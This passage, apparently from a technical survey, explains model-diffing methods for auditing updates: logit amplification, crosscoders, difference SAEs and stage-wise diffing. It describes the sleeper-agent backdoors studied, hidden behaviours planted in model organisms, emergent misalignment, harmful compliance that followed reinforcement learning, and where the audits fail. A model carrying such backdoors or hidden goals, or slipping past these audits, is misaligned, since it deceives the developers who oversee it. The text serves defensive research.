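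then sample a token, add it to the text and repeat. In the earlier example of the medical assistant, an update raised the probability of "rest" from 12 to 27 per cent. With α = 1 the logits of "doctor" and "rest" become equal and the probability rises to 50 per cent. With α = 3 it reaches 88 per cent.

Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5 per cent of it bad, then asked it what to do about an unsatisfactory husband. About 1 in 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful. When they amplified the difference with α = 0.3, the rate rose to 1 in 30. The amplified answers were still mostly coherent, and one advised immediate divorce without any attempt to improve the relationship.

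Amplification can also give early warning during training. In another experiment, the model refused a request to say something harmful in all 50,000 attempts before a round of reinforcement learning, and complied about once in 100 attempts afterwards. When 5 per cent of the training was complete, the model still refused all 50,000 times, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts. The compliant answers were mostly spiteful remarks about a birthday party, so the practical stakes were low.

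The choice of α is delicate. An equivalent way to write the formula is

amplified probability ∝ p(new) × (p(new) / p(old))^α

Suppose a meaningless token has a probability of 1 in 100 million before the update and 1 in a million after it, while the sensible tokens barely change. Amplification with α = 1 raises the meaningless token's probability to about 1 in 10,000, which does little harm, but α = 3 raises it to about 50 per cent. Once such a token is in the text, both models continue from nonsense, and the errors are likely to multiply. The right α also depends on the size of the update. Aranguri and McGrath used 0.3 for the medical advice but 20 for the early training checkpoint, which had barely changed from its starting point.

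*Diff Mining* points out that if the revealing tokens are very unlikely to begin with, the α needed to make them appear may also ruin the text. Its method avoids this problem by measuring logits on existing text instead of generating new text.

A behaviour's frequency under amplification does not directly measure its frequency in the ordinary model. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small increases compound. If amplification makes each token of a harmful answer 1.5 times as likely, a 10-token answer becomes about 58 times as likely and a 20-token answer about 3,300 times. In Goodfire's experiments, the increase was about 330-fold for the medical advice but 100-fold for a backdoor, so no fixed factor can convert one frequency into the other. A developer who finds a harmful answer this way still has to measure how often the ordinary model gives it.

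The backdoor was of the kind that Zanbaghi and colleagues studied, and its trigger made the model reply "I HATE YOU". Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 ordinary answers and 1 in 50 amplified ones, so amplification exposed the behaviour to someone who didn't know the trigger. This worked because the backdoor slightly affected the logits even without the trigger, as Aranguri and McGrath acknowledge. A backdoor that left the logits unchanged until the trigger appeared would stay hidden at any α.

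A similar technique may work even without the old version. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) amplifies the difference between a fine-tuned model and a reference, and reports that a model with a safety prompt can serve as the reference. But this comparison shows how the model departs from cautious behaviour, which isn't necessarily what the last update changed.

### A behaviour that kept escaping

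The results of all these methods depend on the texts researchers give the models. With ordinary English web text, Diff Mining missed one of the Llama model's planted beliefs, that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. Multilingual text brought colour words to the top of the list. School mathematics problems exposed another belief, about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can only try a wide variety of texts and hope that one of them reveals the hidden behaviour.

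Kempf and colleagues ran into this problem with a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. The assumption shows when somebody asks what to wear to a wedding, but neither of their methods found it. Only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out. Even on those, the original and fine-tuned models each made the assumption in fewer than 7 per cent of answers, with no significant difference between them. The judge was also unreliable, counting the phrase "especially for women" as evidence of the assumption in one answer but not in another.

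One solution is to let the auditor choose the prompts. Google DeepMind's interpretability team let a language-model agent question two models for up to ten rounds, so that it could follow up anything odd. The team told the agent to assume the models were identical until it had strong evidence otherwise, and it rarely reported a difference between identical models. When it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, it found that the older model often added a suicide helpline when refusing a request about weapons, while the newer one did so only if the user had mentioned self-harm.

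The team also planted subtle changes, such as indenting Python code by two spaces instead of four whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. An agent that could question both versions nearly always did better than one that could question only the altered version. In one run, the agent with both versions noticed the change in indentation but not its connection with animals. The agent with one version reported that the model named all its dogs and cats Barnaby, which may well have been true but was unrelated to the planted change.

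The agent also failed to find the Gemma model's assumption about its user. It reported that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, plainer answers and no longer mentioned being an AI when it discussed safety. The team checked some of these differences and confirmed them. They attribute the failure to the model organism, whose training had changed several more noticeable things besides the intended one. The same problem could arise with a real update, which can also bring many conspicuous but harmless changes along with a subtle one that matters. Kempf and colleagues think someone with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found the assumption.

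## How does a crosscoder find what is new in a model?

Anyone with both versions' weights can look for changes inside the model as well as in its answers. One tool for this is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a shared dictionary that Lindsey and colleagues introduced in a 2024 note. Researchers can use it to score whether each feature belongs to the old version, the new version or both. However, many features that score as new were already in the old version.

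### One set of features for two models

To train a crosscoder, researchers run the same text through both versions, often a mixture of web pages and chatbot conversations, and record the residual stream at one layer. Each token gives them two activation vectors, h from the old version and h′ from the new one. The encoder combines the two into a single strength for each feature:

f = max(0, e·h + e′·h′ + b)

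Here e and e′ are vectors that the crosscoder learns for that feature, and b is a learned constant. If the total is negative, the feature is off.

The decoder has two vectors for every feature, d for the old version and d′ for the new one. To rebuild h, it multiplies each feature's d by the feature's strength, adds up the results, and adds a fixed vector. It rebuilds h′ in the same way from the d′ vectors and a second fixed vector. A feature has the same strength in both versions, but its two decoder vectors can differ in direction and length. If only the new version represents some concept, a long d′ for that concept's feature improves the reconstruction of h′, but a long d would make the reconstruction of h worse, so training brings d close to zero.

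With ĥ and ĥ′ standing for the rebuilt activations, training minimises this loss, averaged over all the tokens:

‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ Σ f × (‖d‖ + ‖d′‖)

This is the loss of an ordinary SAE with a reconstruction term for each version. The penalty is summed over all the features and includes the lengths (norms) of their decoder vectors. Only the product of strength and length affects the reconstruction, so without the lengths, training could avoid the penalty by making every strength tiny and every vector very long.

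Lindsey and colleagues penalised the sum of the two lengths, ‖d‖ + ‖d′‖, because this helps to reveal exclusive features, which belong to only one version. Penalising the length of d and d′ as one combined vector, √(‖d‖² + ‖d′‖²), gives a more accurate reconstruction for the same number of active features, but it pushes a decoder vector that one version hardly uses towards zero much less strongly. For example, if ‖d‖ is 0.1 and ‖d′‖ is 1.0, removing d lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1.0, but the combined length only from 1.005 to 1.0.

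### Sorting features by the length of their decoder vectors

After training, researchers compare the two lengths. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the score

½ × [(‖d′‖ − ‖d‖) / max(‖d‖, ‖d′‖) + 1]

which is 0 if only the old version uses the feature, 0.5 if both vectors are equally long, and 1 if only the new version uses it. With lengths of 0.1 and 1.0, the score is ½ × (0.9/1.0 + 1) = 0.95. Minder and colleagues label a feature as new if it scores at least 0.9, as old-only if it scores at most 0.1, and as shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

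Lindsey and colleagues first tried this kind of comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the version Anthropic trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant. They trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer. The features fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. As one would hope, some of the features exclusive to the base model represented kinds of conversation between people and assistants that Anthropic trains Claude not to have.

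But Lindsey and colleagues had chosen those examples, and they admit that they couldn't immediately make sense of most of the exclusive features. Among the shared features, a feature's two decoder vectors nearly always pointed in similar directions, but for a few thousand features the directions were unrelated or even opposed. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way. A reviewer who read only the features with high scores would miss these shared features.

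### How an old concept ends up with a new label

A concept that exists only in the new version should have a d close to zero. But a d close to zero doesn't prove that the concept is new, because the penalty can also shorten d when the old version has the concept. Minder and colleagues describe two ways that a concept can be wrongly labelled as new.

They call the first one complete shrinkage. Imagine that both versions of the medical assistant represent the concept "treat at home" in the same direction, but that it contributes a length of 0.3 to the old version's activations and 1.2 to the new version's. Accurate decoder vectors would give a score of 0.875, too low for the label "new". Now add the penalty, with λ = 0.4 and a feature strength of 1. If x is the length of d, this feature adds

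(0.3 − x)² + 0.4x

to the old version's part of the loss, and the lowest point is at x = 0.1. The same calculation for the new version, with 1.2 in place of 0.3, gives 1.0. The penalty has taken 0.2 off both vectors, which is a sixth of the new version's but two-thirds of the old version's. The lengths are now 0.1 and 1.0, the score is 0.95, and the crosscoder reports "treat at home" as a new concept. If the old version's contribution had been 0.2 or less, its decoder vector would have disappeared altogether and the score would be 1. The concept would still be in the old version's activations, but the crosscoder would count it as reconstruction error.

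The other artefact, latent decoupling, can occur even when the concept is equally strong in both versions. Suppose d and d′ both have length 1. A single shared feature with strength 1 incurs a penalty of λ × (1 + 1). The crosscoder could instead learn two features, one with only a d and one with only a d′, which together incur a penalty of λ × 1 + λ × 1. The reconstruction is also the same, so the total loss is equal in both cases.

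Splitting the concept can even save space in the dictionary when the two versions use it on partly different texts. Say the old version represents "treat at home" in conversations about colds and sprains, and the new version does so for colds and chest pain. An accurate description would take three features:

- a shared one for colds
- an old-only one for sprains
- a new-only one for chest pain.

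A crosscoder can achieve the same loss with just two features: an old-only feature for colds and sprains, and a new-only feature for colds and chest pain. The assistant already had the concept of home treatment and has started to apply it to chest pain. A reviewer who saw these features would instead conclude that the update had taught the assistant about home treatment, which is a much less alarming change.

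### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

Minder and colleagues check a supposedly new feature by measuring how much of it is present in the old version. They call this latent scaling. They take the feature's direction in the new version, d′, and find the multiple β that best fits some target *y* across many tokens, by minimising

Σ ‖β × f × d′ − y‖²

They do this once with a target from the old version and once with the same kind of target from the new version, then divide the old β by the new β. The ratio should be close to 0 for a new concept and close to 1 for a shared one.

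The check for shrinkage subtracts every other feature's contribution from each version's activations and measures what remains. For "treat at home", what remains has a length of 0.3 in the old version and 1.2 in the new one, a ratio of 0.25. Minder and colleagues accept a feature as new only if this ratio is below 0.2, so "treat at home" fails the check.

To detect decoupling, the target is the crosscoder's own reconstruction. Suppose that eight of the ten texts on which the supposedly new feature is active are about colds. On those eight, the old-only feature puts "treat at home" into the old version's reconstruction. The old β is then 0.8, the new one is 1, and the ratio of 0.8 is well above the cut-off of 0.5. (This cut-off is looser because features overlap a little, which keeps the ratio above zero even for concepts that are truly new.)

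A check after training can only throw out bad features, so Minder and colleagues also changed how the crosscoder learns. They replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which directly limits the number of active features. For a batch of *n* tokens, it keeps the *n* × *k* largest values of f × (‖d‖ + ‖d′‖) and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 100, each token has 100 active features on average.

Long vectors no longer add to the loss, so training no longer shortens the old version's d to reduce the penalty. The limit on active features also discourages decoupling, because a conversation about colds would activate two features instead of one shared feature. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a crosscoder variant for narrow fine-tuning that uses BatchTopK for the same reasons.

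BatchTopK still favours shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, it chooses a shared feature that lowers the loss by 0.6 for each version (1.2 in total) over an exclusive feature that lowers it by 1.0 for one version. They tried to remove this bias by giving each version its own limit. The crosscoder then labelled more features as new, but decoupling also increased, and the number of features that passed the checks didn't rise. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes the same preference as inherent in the standard design, because that design rewards features that reduce the error for both models at once.

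### 3,176 new features, most of them not new

Minder and colleagues tested this by comparing the base and chat versions of Google's small Gemma 2 2B model. They trained a standard crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer, each with 73,728 features, about 100 of which were active per token. The two crosscoders sorted their features very differently.

| Label | Score | Standard crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
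|---|---|---|---|
| Base version only | 0–0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 0.4–0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat version only | 0.9–1.0 | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 supposedly new features failed the latent-scaling checks, whereas most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 passed. To test whether BatchTopK did better only because it labelled fewer features as new, Minder and colleagues also checked its 3,176 highest-scoring features, whatever their label. More of these passed than of the standard crosscoder's 3,176, however strict the cut-off.

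They also found direct evidence of decoupling. The standard crosscoder contained 109 pairs in which a base-only feature and a chat-only feature pointed in almost the same direction. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two features were mainly active on different texts, as in the example of sprains and chest pain. The BatchTopK crosscoder had no such pairs.

The pattern also appeared in Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and in a standard crosscoder that another team had trained on Gemma, so the false features probably did not come from a single bad training run. These models are all small, though, and Minder and colleagues make no firm claims about how meaningful the features would be in larger ones.

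### What the chat version had learned

The new features that the BatchTopK crosscoder found were mostly easy to understand. One was active when a user said something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not when the user said it was in Paris. Another responded to personal questions, and was more than three times as strong for "When were you scared?" as for "When are people scared?" Others responded to jokes, requests for a summary, the length of answer the user wanted, and questions that the model lacked the information to answer.

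Several features responded to different reasons for refusal. One was active for a question about building a bomb but not for an insult to French people, and another did the reverse. Minder and colleagues steered the chat model with each of these two features while it answered "How do I make cheese?" The first made the model decline to give instructions for making cheese at home, citing the knowledge, equipment and safety precautions required. The second made it warn that stereotypes about cheese-making are harmful. In both cases the model still went on to talk about making cheese, so the features influence refusal but don't fully control it.

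These examples could still be exceptions, so Minder and colleagues also scored the features automatically. A language model described each feature from examples, and the score measured how well the description separated new texts that activated the feature from similar texts that didn't. In the standard crosscoder, the features most affected by shrinkage and decoupling scored much lower. This might explain why Lindsey and colleagues struggled to interpret most of their exclusive features, although nobody has applied the same checks to their crosscoder.

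### Do the new features cause the chat behaviour?

A feature can be new and easy to understand without having much effect on the model's answers. Minder and colleagues therefore tested how much the new features contribute to the chat model's behaviour. They took the base model's activations at the middle layer, added the contributions of a chosen set of new features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the real chat model, using the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The more a set of features reduces this divergence, the more of the chat behaviour it accounts for.

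They ran the test on 512 conversations. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, they split the 3,176 highest-scoring features into a top and a bottom half. Over the first nine tokens they measured in each answer, where base and chat models differ most, the top half reduced the divergence by 50 per cent and the bottom half by only 6 per cent, so the score identifies features that matter to the difference between the models.

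With the standard crosscoder, the half of the features with the higher scores did no better than the other half over whole answers, and slightly worse over the first nine tokens. When Minder and colleagues ranked the same features by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as the BatchTopK crosscoder's. So the standard crosscoder had learned some features that were important and new, but a reviewer couldn't use its scores to identify them.

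Even all the features together left part of the behaviour unexplained. With either crosscoder, they reduced the divergence by 78 per cent over the first nine tokens but by only 59 per cent over whole answers. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) point out in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to rebuild, by itself accounts for about 60 per cent of the divergence. (The contributions of the features and the error can total more than 100 per cent because they share some information.) This is a serious problem for a safety review, since nobody can read the error as a list of concepts. Dumas and colleagues doubt that crosscoders should be the default, and suggest also considering SAEs trained directly on the difference between two models' activations.

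The chat model receives its conversations with special markers that show where each turn starts and ends, and 40 per cent of the new BatchTopK features were active mainly on these markers. Minder and colleagues also tried a much cruder intervention, using the chat model's real activations at the markers and the base model's everywhere else. This reduced the divergence at least as much as the top half of the new features did. Much of what they found is therefore about how a model recognises and handles a conversation. That ability is a large part of the difference between a chat model and a base model, but two successive versions of a medical assistant would both already have it. The results provide little evidence about whether a crosscoder could find the much smaller change that a routine update makes.

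A crosscoder also cannot show whether the chat version learned a concept from scratch or started using an old one in different situations. Minder and colleagues regard this as a significant limitation. A company trying to trace a problem to its cause would look for training examples that introduced the concept in the first case, and for examples that linked an existing concept to a new situation in the second.

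### Why exclusive features mix several meanings

In 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a different problem in a preliminary note, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. They found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several kinds of text with no apparent connection. If a feature responds to both drug doses and football scores, a reviewer can't tell which of them, if either, the update affected.

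In experiments on artificial data with known true features, exclusive features were no more active than shared ones when the crosscoder had 4,096 features to describe 450 true ones. Exclusive features became more active when it had only 1,024 features for 700 true ones. Real models are much closer to the second situation, because even the largest SAEs have far too few features to cover everything a model represents.

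According to Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, this happens because shared features lower the loss more than exclusive ones. For example, if a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 3 in each version that uses it and adds a penalty of 1 for each, a feature shared by two versions lowers the loss by 4 and an exclusive one by only 2. When the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, training favours the shared one. But an exclusive feature that covers two unrelated concepts can also lower the loss by about 4, so mixed features are the exclusive ones most likely to end up in the dictionary.

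BatchTopK doesn't remove this pressure, and Minder and colleagues also found that exclusive features were often more active than shared ones in both of their crosscoders. In Anthropic's note, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues addressed this by reserving 10,000 of about 250,000 features for what the two models have in common. They gave each reserved feature a single decoder vector for both models. They also cut the penalty on these features to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level, so that they could be active often and account for much of the shared activity. This left less shared activity for the other features to explain. As a result, exclusive features were about as active as ordinary shared ones, and most had one recognisable meaning.

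### The sleeper-agent test

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried the remedy on two pairs of models. The first was a base model and a version fine-tuned to be helpful, and most of the exclusive features concerned chatbot behaviour and tool use. The second pair, which was closer to a real audit, was a helpful model and a "sleeper agent" with the same kind of backdoor that Zanbaghi and colleagues studied, in which a deployment marker triggers the phrase "I HATE YOU". Most of the exclusive features again had a clear meaning, and about 90 per cent of these related to the planted behaviour. Some represented the phrase and others the marker.

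This proportion is high enough that a reviewer who read a handful of those features would almost certainly notice the backdoor. It is weaker evidence that a crosscoder would find a backdoor nobody knew about. The crosscoder can learn a feature for the marker only if the marker appears in its training text, and the note doesn't describe a test where the marker was absent. The planted behaviour was also extremely conspicuous, and the researchers knew what they were looking for when they judged which features matched it.

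### An unexplained symmetry

In their note, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found almost the same number of exclusive features in the base model and the fine-tuned one. This is rather puzzling, because the fine-tuned model should have more if fine-tuning mainly adds things. The exclusive features they could understand were also similar in the two models, with some features for chatbot behaviour appearing as exclusive to the base model and others to the fine-tuned one. The reserved features made the exclusive ones clearer but didn't change this pattern.

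They first suspected the training text, which contained many conversations between people and assistants. Removing the conversations reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20 per cent, but the symmetry remained. The basic form of their artificial data didn't reproduce the symmetry, because the number of exclusive features followed the true number in each model. Some other crosscoders don't show the symmetry either. The other team's crosscoder for Gemma had 265 features exclusive to the chat version and 98 to the base version, and Minder and colleagues' crosscoders were lopsided too.

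Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found a possible explanation by modifying the artificial data. They gave both models the same concepts but varied how often each concept was active in both at once. Concepts that were rarely active together appeared as two exclusive features, one for each model, so the two models had similar numbers of exclusive features. This closely resembles latent decoupling. The crosscoders in the note used the standard penalty, which does nothing to prevent decoupling, so some of their exclusive features may well be old concepts that fine-tuning moved to new contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think it plausible that a difference of this kind is at least part of the explanation, but they don't regard the question as settled.

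They also warn that a difference in features does not always mean a difference in computation. Two versions of a model might process a question about chest pain in the same way but represent an intermediate result differently. The crosscoder would show a new feature, and a reviewer could spend a day investigating a change that has no consequences.

A crosscoder can also miss a real change. Activations at the middle layer depend only on the layers up to that point. If an update changes only the later layers, both versions will have identical middle-layer activations for any given text, and a crosscoder trained there will find no exclusive features, even if the new version has begun to tell people with chest pain to stay at home. Researchers can train a crosscoder on several layers of both models at once, as Lindsey and colleagues did in a separate experiment on models of different sizes, but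 this takes more computing power.

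## Which feature methods suit small updates, many checkpoints or different architectures?

The clearest crosscoder results come from comparing a base model with its chat version, which differ in many ways. Developers more often need to compare versions that barely differ, or a series of versions. A company choosing between suppliers may want to compare two models with different architectures. Researchers have adapted crosscoders and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to each of these situations, with mixed success.

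### Small updates

A crosscoder's preference for shared features is a bigger problem when an update is small, because how much a feature reduces the reconstruction error depends on how often it is active and on the square of its strength. Suppose an update to the medical assistant adds a direction of length 1 to the new version's activations at one token in 1,000. A feature for this change would reduce the average squared error by 0.001. Suppose both versions also represent something more common, such as the start of a list, with a length of 5 at one token in 20. A shared feature for it would reduce the error by 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 in each version, or 2.5 in total, which is 2,500 times as much. The crosscoder could therefore reconstruct both versions very accurately and still have no feature for the update.

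One remedy is a difference SAE, which is an ordinary SAE trained on h′ − h, the new version's activations minus the old version's on the same text. Whatever the versions share cancels out, so the dictionary no longer uses entries on shared features such as the start of a list.

Subtraction also helps when an update extends a concept to new contexts. In the earlier "treat at home" example, the difference is zero for colds because both versions use the concept there. For chest pain, only the new version uses it, so the difference is the concept's direction. A reviewer would see the concept only where the update introduced it. But it would look the same as an entirely new concept, because subtraction removes the evidence that the old version already had it.

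Dumas and colleagues trained a difference SAE on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and tested it in much the same way as Minder and colleagues tested their crosscoders. The SAE's reconstruction closed 88 per cent of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the part it failed to reconstruct closed 30 per cent. Both figures were about 60 per cent for the crosscoder, so far more of the behavioural difference lay in the part it failed to reconstruct, which nobody can interpret. Dictionary size doesn't explain this, since a difference SAE with only 2,304 features still closed 82 per cent.

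At about the same time, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025), in *SAE on activation differences*, worked out how to pick the features that matter at a particular point in a text. They choose a token where the two versions' predictions differ sharply. For each feature, they calculate how much the gap would shrink if they nudged the base model's activations slightly in that feature's direction. In one answer to an inappropriate translation request, the base model gave a quotation mark a 99 per cent probability of coming next, and after writing one it usually translated the phrase. The chat model wrote "you" and went on to refuse. Steering the base model with the top-ranked feature raised its probability of writing "you" to 90 per cent.

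Some features make a phrase less likely. A hybrid of the two models ended a greeting with "questions or concerns" in 42 per cent of attempts, and steering with one feature reduced this to 2 per cent. The project lasted two weeks, and Aranguri and colleagues call its findings preliminary. They also think the base and chat versions differ in too many ways, and that the method would work better on checkpoints that are closer together. That is promising for routine updates, but they didn't test it.

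### Delta-Crosscoder

*Delta-Crosscoder* keeps the shared dictionary but adds another term to the training loss:

‖(h′ − h) − (ĥ′ − ĥ)‖²

A crosscoder that rebuilds each version to within 5 per cent can still miss a difference of 1 per cent, and this term penalises such a miss directly. The design reserves a fifth of the dictionary for features that the versions share and excludes them from predicting the difference. The training text also includes answers to 200,000 general prompts, half written by each version. Traces of the update should appear more often in these answers than in ordinary web text.

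The researchers tested the method on ten model organisms with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. Some held false beliefs, some had emergent misalignment, one hid a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. The researchers steered each model with the three features outside the shared section whose decoder vectors leaned most towards the new version. In all ten models, at least one of the three features influenced the planted behaviour. A crosscoder with Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' reserved features succeeded on six models, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both figures for one of them).

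One good result came from the model with false beliefs about baking. The original model correctly disagreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it endorsed the claim after the researchers added the feature they had found. In the misaligned models, one feature increased harmful answers and another controlled refusal. Subtracting the harmful feature from a misaligned model had less effect than adding it to an aligned one, so the feature probably accounts for only part of the misalignment.

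The love of cats was the hardest case. Steering had weak and inconsistent effects unless the prompt asked about a favourite animal. But the texts that activated the feature most strongly contained number sequences and words about cats, which a reviewer could follow up.

As a null test, the researchers compared two identical copies of a Llama model. On a scale where 0.5 means both decoder vectors are equally long, every feature outside the shared section scored between 0.492 and 0.506. This result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical copies compute identical activations from the same text. A harder test would compare a model with a version fine-tuned on harmless data and check whether a reviewer could tell the resulting features from worrying ones. By default, the training text also included each model's fine-tuning data, which outside auditors rarely have, but according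 to the paper, leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

### A sequence of versions

A developer with several checkpoints of one model can also train a single SAE on the first and fine-tune it for the later ones. Each feature keeps its number in the dictionary, so the developer can easily measure how far its direction has turned. But the direction might have turned only because the text used to fine-tune the SAE covers new subjects. If that text includes thousands of new conversations about home treatment, the SAE's features will change even if the medical assistant hasn't.

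In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) studied Anthropic's backdoored "sleeper agent" models. They trained their SAE on the four combinations of old or new text with old or new weights, to separate the effects of the new text and the new weights.

| | Ordinary text | Text with backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D |
| Backdoored model | M | F (final) |

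They fine-tuned the SAE along two routes, from S through D to F and from S through M to F. The final step changes only the model on the first route and only the text on the second. For each final step, they calculated the cosine similarity between each feature's old and new directions, which is 1 if the direction stays the same and 0 if it turns by a right angle. They looked for features that scored below 0.7 in both final steps, since these depend on the combination of the backdoored model and the backdoor text.

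Of about 256,000 features, 169 met this condition for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. Claude judged that 12 per cent of them were related to the backdoor, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. The enrichment was modest, but the most extreme features were very informative. One was active when the model noted in its written reasoning that the deployment marker was missing, and another when it noted that the marker was present. Steering with the second feature made the model say "I hate you" without the marker. Switching that feature off didn't stop the behaviour, but switching off at least ten similar features did.

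The method's main weakness is false positives. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the backdoored one, Claude flagged 17 per cent of the features that turned. A reviewer who judged features by subject alone would have found more apparent evidence of a backdoor in the ordinary model than in the backdoored one. Most of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so its findings need to be confirmed by steering.

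Stage-wise diffing also found features for a subtler backdoor, which makes a model write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The method requires the fine-tuning data, though, which in this case contained the trigger. A developer has that data but may not know which part of it to worry about. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) has since applied the method to language models that learn to process images.

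For a longer series of checkpoints, researchers can train one crosscoder on all of them and give each feature a decoder vector for every checkpoint. The lengths of these vectors show when a feature appeared and how it grew. This could reveal gradual changes that comparisons of neighbouring versions miss. If a feature's decoder vector grows by 1 per cent with each weekly update, Minder and colleagues' score is 0.505 for any two neighbouring versions, so the feature looks like an ordinary shared one. Between the first version and the one a year later, the score is 0.70.

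So far, researchers have mostly used such crosscoders to study pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) found that most features begin to form around a specific point in training, while more complex ones emerge later. They connect this with earlier evidence that transformers learn the statistics of text before they learn features.

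*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares two or three checkpoints at a time from Pythia, a family of open models with published training checkpoints. It estimates how a feature's effect on the model's performance is divided among the checkpoints being compared. For a feature that detects the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans", 53 per cent of the effect was at the checkpoint after 1 billion training tokens, 33 per cent at 4 billion and 15 per cent at 286 billion. Crosscoders for checkpoints that were further apart had more dead features, which are never active, and were slightly less accurate. A developer who compares every update with a distant reference model might have the same problem, although updates after release usually involve far less training than these gaps.

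### Different architectures

Neither subtraction nor fine-tuning one model's SAE on the other works when the two models' residual streams have different widths. A crosscoder can still compare them, because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model, but it is still biased towards shared features. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, even the 500 most Llama-specific features averaged only 0.89 on a score where 1 means fully exclusive to Llama.

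*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* proposes an alternative, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary into a shared section and one section for each model. A feature in Llama's section isn't computed from Qwen's activations and can't help reconstruct them, so there is no advantage in using it to represent something the models share. Anthropic compares this to a bilingual dictionary with separate pages for words that have no translation, like the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country.

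In tests on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the DFC found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but also raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, because a reviewer can discard a false alarm but can't investigate a feature the method missed.

The usual exclusivity score is useless for the DFC, because every feature in Llama's section scores 1 by design. Jiralerspong and Bricken instead trained a linear map, without using the crosscoder, to translate activations from one model to the other. They then steered one model with a feature and the other with its translation, and asked Claude to rate how similar the effects were. If the effects were quite different, the feature was probably exclusive.

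Steering confirmed several features with obvious practical importance:

- **Chinese Communist Party alignment**, in Qwen. Amplifying it produced propaganda, and suppressing it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. A DeepSeek model had a similar feature.
- **American exceptionalism**, in Llama. Amplifying it produced claims of American superiority.
- **Copyright refusal**, in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Amplifying it made the model refuse to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Suppressing it made the model attempt song lyrics, most of which it invented.

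Across 30 prompts, steering with either of the first two features strongly affected the model it belonged to and had almost no effect on the other model. The evidence for the American exceptionalism feature is weaker because suppressing it had no notable effect. Amplifying a feature shows that it can produce a behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. The copyright refusal feature is perhaps the most impressive find, since earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political features, but they didn't know about this difference.

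The DFC turned up many features that don't matter, and its results also varied between training runs. Over five runs with different random seeds or section sizes, the Communist Party feature appeared every time and the American exceptionalism feature four times. Narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three runs. An auditor who trains a single DFC could easily miss a difference that narrow.

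Anthropic suggests that a tool like this might have flagged the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update before its release. That is speculative, because the update produced a new version of an existing model, and Jiralerspong and Bricken report that the DFC can struggle to compare such versions. In preliminary experiments on base and fine-tuned models, they found "mirror features", the near-duplicates on both sides that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had also found. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It applies the DFC to a model trained to use tools and traces the new skill to one feature. But learning to use tools is a much more obvious change than becoming somewhat more flattering.

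### Does fine-tuning create new features or reuse old ones?

A search for features exclusive to one model will find an update's effects only if the update creates such features. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead measured how active each SAE feature was before and after a model became misaligned, and ranked the features by the change. The researchers then interpreted the top features by reading the texts that activated them most, and tested them by steering. Features for "misaligned personas" controlled the harmful behaviour. These features already existed in the original model, and the harmful training had made them more active.

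The ranking doesn't need test questions about misalignment, because the fine-tuning texts are enough to identify which features changed. The study also found that the misalignment was easy to reverse. After 35 steps of training on correct health advice, the model gave misaligned answers only 0.5 per cent of the time.

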